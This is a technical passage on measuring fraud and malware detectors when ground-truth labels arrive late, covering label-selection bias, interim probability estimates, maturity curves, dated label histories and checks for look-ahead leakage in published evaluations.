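The model's decisions can also determine which labels arrive. For instance, a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 applicants would default and the model rejects 700 of them, but the lender approves a random 10% of rejected applicants as a check. The lender will see about 70 defaults among the applicants approved as a check and 300 among those the model approved. The model's detection rate will seem to be 70/370 = 19% instead of 70%.

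Prati and de Faria simulated this situation in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. Over 200 runs, scoring only the labelled items made the detection rate 43 percentage points too low on average. Delay on its own did little harm, with an average error close to zero over 200 runs of a similar simulation. One run with slow labels for the positive class gave a detection rate of 0.86 instead of 0.71, but that may be chance. The detection rate depends only on the positive items, so if their labels are all equally delayed, the score is out of date but not otherwise wrong.

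Waiting for outcomes does more harm when they take years to arrive. Yin and colleagues trained models to predict which mortgages would default within seven years. Models trained only on loans with complete outcomes made larger errors in predicting the default rates of recent loans than models that counted every loan without a default as good. Waiting 90 days for card disputes does a bank much less harm, but the bank still can't measure how well its model detects a fraud scheme that started last month.

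### Following a prediction until its label arrives

A model keeps learning before a payment's label arrives, so the model's prediction for that payment can change. Continuous re-evaluation measures these changes. Grzenda and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes it. The evaluator stores the first prediction, runs the updated model on the same payment at intervals, and scores all the predictions once the label arrives.

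Suppose a customer reports on 25 June that a payment from 1 June was fraudulent. The model classified it as genuine on 1 and 8 June and as fraudulent from 15 June, so it took two weeks to correct its first prediction. This is useful to know if investigators can still block the card on 15 June. But counting the last prediction when reporting the model's accuracy at authorisation would be look-ahead leakage, as with later payments on a card.

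Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, tested the method with 15 classifiers on six artificial and six real data streams, including card fraud. They compared each first prediction with one made after 100 more labels had arrived. The later predictions recovered accuracy lost to label delay on streams with concept drift, but not on stable streams, where new labels added little. Creating artificial examples of the rare class gave a further detectable gain in only one of the real-data configurations.

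A window of 100 labels is short for card fraud. At the 0.17% fraud rate of one widely used public dataset, only about one window in six would contain any fraud.

Continuous re-evaluation doesn't give a score for June on 30 June, because a prediction can't be scored until its label arrives. It also requires every label to arrive eventually. The survey suggests leaving out items whose labels never arrive, but this brings back the bias in the lender example.

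### Counting a pending payment by its probability

Prati and de Faria instead estimate the missing labels. They describe which labels are available at time t with an observation mask:

O_k(t) = 1 if k + Δ_k ≤ t and A_k = 1, and 0 otherwise

Here k is the time at which the item appeared, Δ_k is its label delay, and A_k is 1 if its label will ever arrive. The evaluator uses the real label where the mask is 1 and an interim estimate, the model's own calibrated probability, where it is 0. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 20% of the payments given a 20% probability of fraud are fraudulent.

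The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a curve that converts the model's raw scores into probabilities, using the items whose labels have arrived.
2. When a new payment arrives, store its probability and add it to the counts in fractions. A flagged payment with a probability of 60% counts as 0.6 of a true positive and 0.4 of a false positive.
3. When the label arrives, remove the fractions and add the actual result.
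4. If the label never arrives, leave the fractions in the counts. In the version that gives old items less and less weight, they gradually fade out.

Suppose a model has scored 2,000 payments, and 1,050 of the labels are still missing.

| Payments | Average probability of fraud | Counted as fraud | Counted as genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 flagged, label known | | 40 | 10 |
| 50 flagged, label pending | 60% | 30 | 20 |
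| 900 not flagged, label known | | 10 | 890 |
| 1,000 not flagged, label pending | 2% | 20 | 980 |

The estimated detection rate is 70/100 = 70%, and the estimated precision is also 70%. Using only the known labels would give 80% for both. Counting every pending payment as genuine would give a detection rate of 80% and a precision of 40%.

The estimate depends on accurate probabilities. If 4% of the unflagged pending payments were fraudulent instead of 2%, the true detection rate would be 70/120 = 58%, but the estimate would stay at 70%. This small error has a large effect because it applies to a thousand payments.

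The method also requires that fraudulent and legitimate payments with the same score be equally likely to have received a label. Card fraud data does not meet this requirement, so a curve fitted to the labels that have arrived would overestimate the fraud rate. Fitting the curve only to payments older than the dispute period would avoid this, but it would mean using older data.

### Where the interim estimate worked

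Prati and de Faria tested the method on a public card-fraud dataset and on NSL-KDD, a collection of normal network connections and attacks. They used real data but simulated the missing labels. Unflagged items always got a label, and flagged items got one only if they were selected for a random 10% check. The table gives the average error in the detection rate over 15 runs, in percentage points.

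| Data | Label delay | Known labels only | With interim estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | none | −24 | −0.4 |
| Network attacks | about 300 items | −25 | −0.4 |
| Network attacks | about 900 for attacks, 100 for normal | −27 | −0.4 |
| Card fraud | none | −43 | −1 |
| Card fraud | about 300 items | −42 | −14 |
| Card fraud | about 900 for frauds, 100 for genuine | −42 | −14 |

The interim estimates recovered the detection rate for network attacks in every case, but they recovered the rate for card fraud only when labels arrived without delay. With delayed labels, the card fraud estimates were still off by 14 points, a third of the original error.

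For network attacks, the known labels gave almost exactly the right precision, while the interim estimates put it nine points too low. Precision depends only on flagged items, and the 10% check was already a random sample of those, so there was no selection bias to correct. In a run that Prati and de Faria examined more closely, the unlabelled flagged items had an average estimated probability of 86% of being attacks, but 96% of them were attacks. An evaluator in this situation could take precision from the random check and use interim estimates only for the detection rate.

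Calibration is essential when estimating accuracy from a model's scores. For card fraud, the F1 score estimated from raw scores was 0.95, but the true value was 0.01. The model had given high scores to the payments it flagged, and the estimate was calculated as if those scores were evidence that the flags were correct. After calibration, the estimate was also 0.01.

The correction can also make the estimate less accurate. In a simulation where every label arrived, but later for positive items than for negative ones, the known labels alone gave the right detection rate on average. Adding interim estimates made the estimated rate 5.5 percentage points too high.

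Another method weights each labelled item by the inverse of its chance of getting a label, so a flagged item with a 10% chance counts ten times. In Prati and de Faria's main experiments, the detection rate estimated this way was within half a percentage point of the true rate, even with delays. They knew the exact chance because they had simulated the checks, but a company that picks items to check by a random draw would know it too.

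The card-fraud results may not apply to a real bank. The simulated classifier raised about 140 false alarms for every fraud it caught. Most of the missing labels were also for flagged payments, as happens when a bank refuses those payments. A bank that instead lets payments through and has investigators check the riskiest ones gets the labels for the riskiest payments first.

### The maturity curve

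Yin and colleagues correct the labels with information from older groups. Their maturity curve gives, for each age, the share of eventual bad outcomes that are already visible:

m(a) = bad outcomes visible by age a / bad outcomes visible by the final age

In the bank example, older months would show that about 35% of a month's frauds are known when the month ends. The bank can then divide the 350 June frauds known at the end of June by 0.35 to estimate a total of 1,000.

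For training, a payment without a fraud report counts as unlabelled instead of genuine. If p is the probability that this type of payment is fraudulent, the probability after a period without a report is

P(fraud | no report) = p(1 − m) / (1 − pm)

With p = 10%, an unreported June payment has a 6.7% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 0.6% for an unreported March payment, where m = 0.95. The model can therefore learn from June's payments without treating all the unreported ones as safe.

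The main experiment used US mortgages issued from 1999 to 2019. For the end of each year from 2006 to 2018, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on the defaults dated up to then and predicted the seven-year default rate of loans from the six most recent years. For the later test years, they used outcomes up to February 2020, before the pandemic. The table gives the median error in the predicted default rate.

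| Training labels | 2006–2012 | 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| No default so far counts as good | 66% | 59% |
| Only loans with complete outcomes | 78% | 116% |
| No default so far counts as unlabelled, with a maturity curve from older loans | 49% | 26% |
| A model that also estimates how long defaults take | 38% | 23% |
| Eventual outcomes, unavailable at the time | 3% | 3% |

Correcting for maturity reduced the error at 12 of the 13 dates. After 2012 it cut the error by more than half, but in 2006–2012 by only 18% to 42%, depending on the method. Default rates changed tenfold during the housing crisis, while the loans most exposed to it were still young. A curve from older loans could not predict how many defaults were still to come, so the corrected rates remained too low.

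The correction mainly changed the predicted level of risk and hardly changed the ranking of loans within a single year. This limits the method's use in security tests where researchers compare detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, because those rates depend only on the ranking. The method should help more with setting thresholds and estimating the amount of fraud in a given month.

Corrected labels also helped with drift alarms, though less clearly. On mortgage data, a common drift detector raised 15 false alarms about falling default rates with uncorrected labels and two to four with corrected ones, but it also missed more real changes when the labels were corrected.

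Yin and colleagues treat the mortgage results as exploratory because they changed parts of the analysis after seeing the data. They then registered a plan before repeating the test on 1.4 million small-business loans and 3.9 million US civil court cases. The correction cut the error by 73% on the loans and 91% on the court cases, compared with counting every unsettled case as a negative, which is a weak baseline. All these experiments used today's records, cut off at each past date, so the records may include revisions made after that date.

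None of this evidence comes from security. Card fraud is the closest match, since a bank has a date for every report and many past months from which to estimate a curve of reporting delays. Software flaws can take years to surface, so few releases are old enough to provide a complete curve. Antivirus verdicts are even harder, because a file's detection count can fall as well as rise.

### When reporting or fraud changes

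A maturity curve from older months is accurate only if people still report at the same speed. Suppose a bank adds a "report fraud" button to its app in June, and customers report 50% of the month's frauds by 30 June instead of 35%. If there were 1,000 frauds in June, the bank receives 500 reports, divides by 0.35 and estimates 1,429 frauds, which is 43% too many. If the true number had fallen from 1,000 to 700, the bank would have received 350 reports, estimated 1,000 frauds and concluded that nothing had changed.

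Yin and colleagues show that, under common timing patterns, faster reporting makes the estimate too high and slower reporting makes it too low. They found the same pattern in patent applications, whose processing times had changed over the years.

A young group's speed is hard to estimate from its own data. In one of their calculations, for a group two years into a seven-year period, it takes 58 times as much data to reach the same precision when the speed is unknown as when it is known. Estimating a separate speed for each group gave no significant improvement in any of their four datasets. Information from outside the labels, such as the launch date of the button, would probably help more.

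If fraudsters start to imitate ordinary payments before labels arrive, the model's fraud probabilities become too low, and an accuracy estimate based on them is typically too high. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period" and simulates blind periods of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card payments. Monitoring without labels always detected changes in the payments' features, but it did not detect a change in which payments were fraudulent when the features stayed the same.

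The maturity curve can reveal such a change sooner because it uses the reports that have already arrived. If June brings 700 reports instead of 350, the curve gives an estimate of 2,000 frauds, while the probabilities of an outdated model may still add up to 1,000. The bank should investigate a gap like this, but it can't tell from the gap alone whether fraud has doubled or customers have begun to report it twice as fast.

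## Checking a dataset for labels from the future

A dataset that keeps only the latest label of each item doesn't show which labels became known after a model's build date.

### What a dataset has to store

An honest test needs the date on which each item appeared and a history of its labels. Every entry in the history has three parts:

- the value, such as "malicious"
- the source, such as an antivirus scan, an analyst or a customer's dispute
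- the date on which the label became known to the people who would train the model.

When a label changes, whoever maintains the dataset adds a new entry and keeps the old ones. Each entry's date has to be the day the label reached the team training the classifier. If a customer disputes a payment on 5 April and that team learns of it on 9 April, the entry is dated 9 April.

With this history, a short function finds the as-of label for any build date T:

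```
function as_of_label(item, T):
    if item.appeared > T:
        return "not in the data yet"
    known = entries in item.history with known_on <= T
    if known is empty:
        return "no label yet"
    return the value of the latest entry in known
```

Here is the function's output for four invented files.

| File | Appeared | Label history | T = 31 March | T = 30 April | Latest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
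| A | 3 March | 3 March: harmless (scan); 20 April: malicious (scan) | harmless | malicious | malicious |
| B | 10 March | 10 March: malicious (scan); 25 March: harmless (analyst) | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| C | 30 March | 2 April: harmless (scan); 9 May: malicious (analyst) | no label yet | harmless | malicious |
| D | 4 April | 4 April: harmless (scan); 18 April: malicious (scan) | not in the data yet | malicious | malicious |

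A model dated 31 March may train only on A and B, both labelled harmless. A researcher who picks files by when they appeared but uses their latest labels would train the model with A and C labelled malicious, although nobody knew in March that they were. After 30 April, only C's label will still change.

Using the latest entry as the label is simple, but it would let a routine scan override an analyst's verdict. A team can rank its sources instead, as long as it doesn't use later labels to choose the ranking.

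Existing software can do this kind of lookup, though not always by default. Feast, a program that stores features for machine-learning models, does it with a point-in-time join. Feast's *Point-in-time joins* explains that the default join checks only the date a value describes. Suppose a bank calculates a merchant's fraud rate for 1 June as 0% and corrects it to 8% on 20 June. A training row for a payment on 2 June can receive the 8%, because Feast uses the most recently created value for a given date. An optional setting also requires the value to have existed by the date of the training row, so the row would receive 0%. The setting works only if the recorded creation dates are right.

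Many datasets provide less information about dates. *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, gives the date of VirusTotal's last analysis and a "year", defined as the year the file was analysed or added to the dataset. Neither field records when the app appeared.

If a file's last analysis was no later than T, its label was already in place on T, so a researcher could keep only those files. But this skews the sample, because it drops every file that somebody scanned again after T, and those may be more popular or more suspicious.

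### When nobody kept the history

A researcher without a label history can assume a fixed delay of d days and train a model dated T only on items that appeared by T − d. The delay has to suit the source of the labels. Card-fraud studies often use about a week, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to how quickly banks block compromised cards. Disputes take much longer. Han and colleagues found that at Ant International, 95% of the fraud reports on April and May payments arrived within 95 days, and 99% within 135 days. These figures are probably too low, because they leave out frauds that nobody had reported by the end of October.

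A fixed delay is wrong for most labels. With a delay of 30 days, the experiment releases a dispute filed on day 2 four weeks late and one filed on day 70 about six weeks early. Leaving out recent items also removes malware still labelled harmless, although a detector in use would train on those wrong labels. Researchers can get a rough range by running the test twice, once with mature labels throughout and once with every recent file labelled harmless. The result with as-of labels will probably lie in between, since antivirus products recognise some new malware at once.

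Reporting results for several label delays shows whether a conclusion depends on the assumed delay. Suppose detector A catches 90% of malware with no delay, 80% with a delay of 30 days and 72% with 90 days, while detector B catches 86%, 82% and 78%. A is better with no delay, but B is better at 30 and 90 days. If B had caught more malware at every delay, the exact delay would matter little for choosing between them.

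The remaining option is to limit the claim. Researchers can state that the score assumes mature training labels and is probably too high for a detector in use. Or, if all the test items appeared after the labels were downloaded, they can use the download date as the model's training date.

### Recovering label dates from the data

An auditor can sometimes work out what period a label describes even when the documentation is wrong. Wang and colleagues did this when they audited the Temporal Graph Benchmark, the non-security benchmark mentioned at the start. Three of its four datasets cover users' daily activity across music genres, Reddit forums or cryptocurrency tokens, and the fourth covers yearly trade between countries.

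According to the documentation, each daily label summarises the week after its date. Wang and colleagues compared a sample of labels with the same users' recorded activity in 17 one-day windows, from eight days before the label's date to eight days after. For example, if a label is 75% rock and 25% jazz, and the listener played six rock songs and two jazz songs on one of those days and a different mix on the others, the label probably describes that day. The researchers also checked how many of the labelled users were active in each window, since a user with no activity in the right window could not have received a label.

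The match peaked sharply on a single day, five days after the label's date. A label that covered a whole week would have matched seven consecutive days about equally well. In the table, 1 means the activity has exactly the same proportions as the label.

| Dataset | Match with the documented week | Match with the single day |
|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Reddit forums | 0.62 | 0.94 |
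| Tokens | 0.85 | 0.97 |

For Reddit and the tokens, every labelled user in the sample was active on that day, compared with fewer than 75% on any other day. The code that generated the labels confirmed this. The music labels match less well because their day overlaps two calendar days in the activity data, so Wang and colleagues assumed the later end.

The test program released each label before its day began. Wang and colleagues changed the program to withhold each label until its day was over, and to process only activity from before the prediction. They then repeated the training, tuning and testing. The table gives scores before and after the correction. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking of the top ten options. NAVIS, the leading method on this task, can use either past labels or past activity.

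| Method | Music genres | Reddit forums | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest label | 0.357 → 0.311 | 0.369 → 0.308 | 0.430 → 0.362 |
| NAVIS with past labels | 0.527 → 0.501 | 0.569 → 0.549 | 0.513 → 0.439 |
| NAVIS with past activity | 0.520 → 0.520 | 0.552 → 0.552 | 0.444 → 0.444 |

In the published scores, NAVIS did better with past labels than with past activity on all three datasets. After the correction, it did better with past activity, although the lead was tiny on Reddit and the token dataset. Among the eight methods that Wang and colleagues ranked, the label version fell from joint first to seventh on the token dataset and from fourth to sixth on the other two.

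In the trade data, all trades in a year carry the same date as that year's label, and the program wrongly processed them before making the prediction. A method that only added up the trades scored a perfect 1.000 before the correction and 0.855 after it.

Matching can recover a label's date only if the label summarises activity that is also in the dataset, and an antivirus verdict doesn't. Security researchers could still repeat the before-and-after comparison by running the same models twice and changing only when the labels become available. The size of the effect won't carry over to malware detectors, because these models received past labels as inputs during the test, but a malware detector normally uses them only for training.

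### Testing a system by rewriting the future

KONTOGRAPH is a system that screens instant euro payments for money laundering. Abolfadl wanted to ensure that none of its 29 features used information from the future. For a payment e made at time t in a stream of payments E, the requirement is

f(e, E) = f(e, payments in E made before t)

The main test, described earlier, replaces all later payments and checks whether earlier feature values change. It runs on randomly generated payments and can catch a leak in any part of the code. Another test calculates every feature with both the software for past data and the software for live payments, and requires identical results.

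Together, the two tests found these three defects:

1. For an account's first payment, a database query counted one earlier payment instead of none.
2. The live software confused an account's role as sender with its role as receiver, so a feature about outgoing payments could use incoming ones.
3. A running total included other payments made in the same millisecond as the payment under review.

Only the third defect let in payments that were not strictly earlier. The other two described the past incorrectly, and comparing the two versions is a good way to catch such errors. Abolfadl states that all three would have inflated the reported performance but doesn't measure by how much. A wrong payment history could just as easily lower a performance score.

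The dataset contains 1.56 million payments, of which 2,995 are criminal. All the data are simulated, so the detection results are weak evidence of how the system would perform at a bank. The defects are more informative, because a query that miscounts an account's first payment would also miscount it in real data.

Because each investigator's verdict has its own date, a long gap between the training and test periods is less necessary. Abolfadl first planned a 30-day gap, which would have removed 79% of the usable data, then shortened the gap to one day.

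The rewriting test could cover labels too. A researcher would change every verdict dated after T, rebuild the training set for a model dated T, and check that the set stays the same.

### Features built from late labels

Later labels can leak into an experiment through its features even when all its training labels are dated correctly. A merchant's past fraud rate is a typical example, because it depends on the labels of other payments.

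Suppose an online shop receives 100 payments in each of the last two weeks of June, and fraudsters attack it in the second week. The bank has to judge a new payment early on 1 July. It could calculate the shop's fraud rate in four ways.

| Payments counted | Labels used | Frauds | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–30 June | final | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| 24–30 June | known on 1 July | 3 of 100 | 3% |
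| 17–23 June | final | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| 17–23 June | known on 1 July | 4 of 100 | 4% |

The 20% includes 17 frauds that customers reported after 1 July. A model trained with such rates learns that a high rate is a strong sign of fraud, and the same rates improve its test results. In use, the rate for this shop would be 3%, so the model could do worse than one trained without the feature. A gap between the training and test periods doesn't fix this, because the later disputes also affect the features of the test payments.

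The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* avoids most of the problem by moving the window back. For a window of n days and a label delay of d days, it calculates

rate = (frauds in the last n + d days − frauds in the last d days) / (payments in the last n + d days − payments in the last d days)

With n = d = 7, the shop's rate is (25 − 20) / (200 − 100) = 5%. One of those five frauds was still unreported on 1 July, so a little leakage remains. The subtraction also removes the payment under review, whose label would otherwise be part of the rate.

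If the bank has the date of every report, it can use the 3% instead. That rate is too low, but it reflects the newest reports. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), a study of online shopping fraud, deliberately uses such incomplete rates to follow recent conditions. Each payment in the training data then needs a rate that was equally incomplete when the payment took place.

Features based on past labels can be useful even without leakage. In *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Byron and colleagues (2025) tested a model that detects criminals using other people's accounts in online sessions at Capital One. The model links each session to earlier ones with the same account, device or internet address, and calculates the fraud rate among them using only labels that investigators had settled by the time of the new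 session. Adding these features raised the probability that the model scored a random fraudulent session above a random genuine one from 82.3% to 84.5%. The model also receives the number of labelled sessions, so it can distinguish a device with no known fraud from one with no known labels.

*Dual-Scale Relational Graph Transformers for Ecosystem-Aware Fraud Detection* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Capital One model that uses a fixed delay for all labels. Each account, device or address has 25 features, which are separated by whether they need the delay. Ten are fraud counts, which have to wait for labels, and the other 15, such as the number of recent sessions, are available at once. Neither study ran its model with leaked labels, so they don't show how much the precaution lowered the scores.

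### Checks on a published paper

Readers can make most of these checks from the paper and the description of its dataset.

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare the date of the label download with the build date that the paper assigns to the model. | If the download came later, some training labels may be from the future. The time between the two dates is the longest possible look-ahead. |
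| Find the date fields in the dataset and read their definitions. | If each item has only one date, or the date is ambiguous, nobody can reconstruct the as-of labels. |
| Compare the gap between training and test with measured delays for the same kind of label. | A week may be enough for blocked cards but is far too short for disputes. |
| Look for features that count frauds, detections or user votes, and find out when the researchers took the count. | Later labels may have entered through the features, even if the training labels are correctly dated. |
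| Check which labels the researchers used to choose settings and alarm thresholds. | The tuning may depend on labels from the future even if the training doesn't. |
| If the model retrains during the test, find out how long each new label takes to arrive. | With instant labels, the score describes a system with an oracle. |
| Look for the score of a trivial method, such as repeating the latest label or adding up recent events. | A nearly perfect score suggests that the inputs contain the answer, as in the trade data. |

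A paper that fails one of these checks may still have an accurate score, because few labels may have changed or the changes may not have mattered. If the code and data are public, a reader can find out more by withholding the newest labels and retraining the model. A large drop in the score means the result depends on how quickly labels arrive. Part of that drop may come from having less recent training data, so only a dated label history can show how much is leakage.
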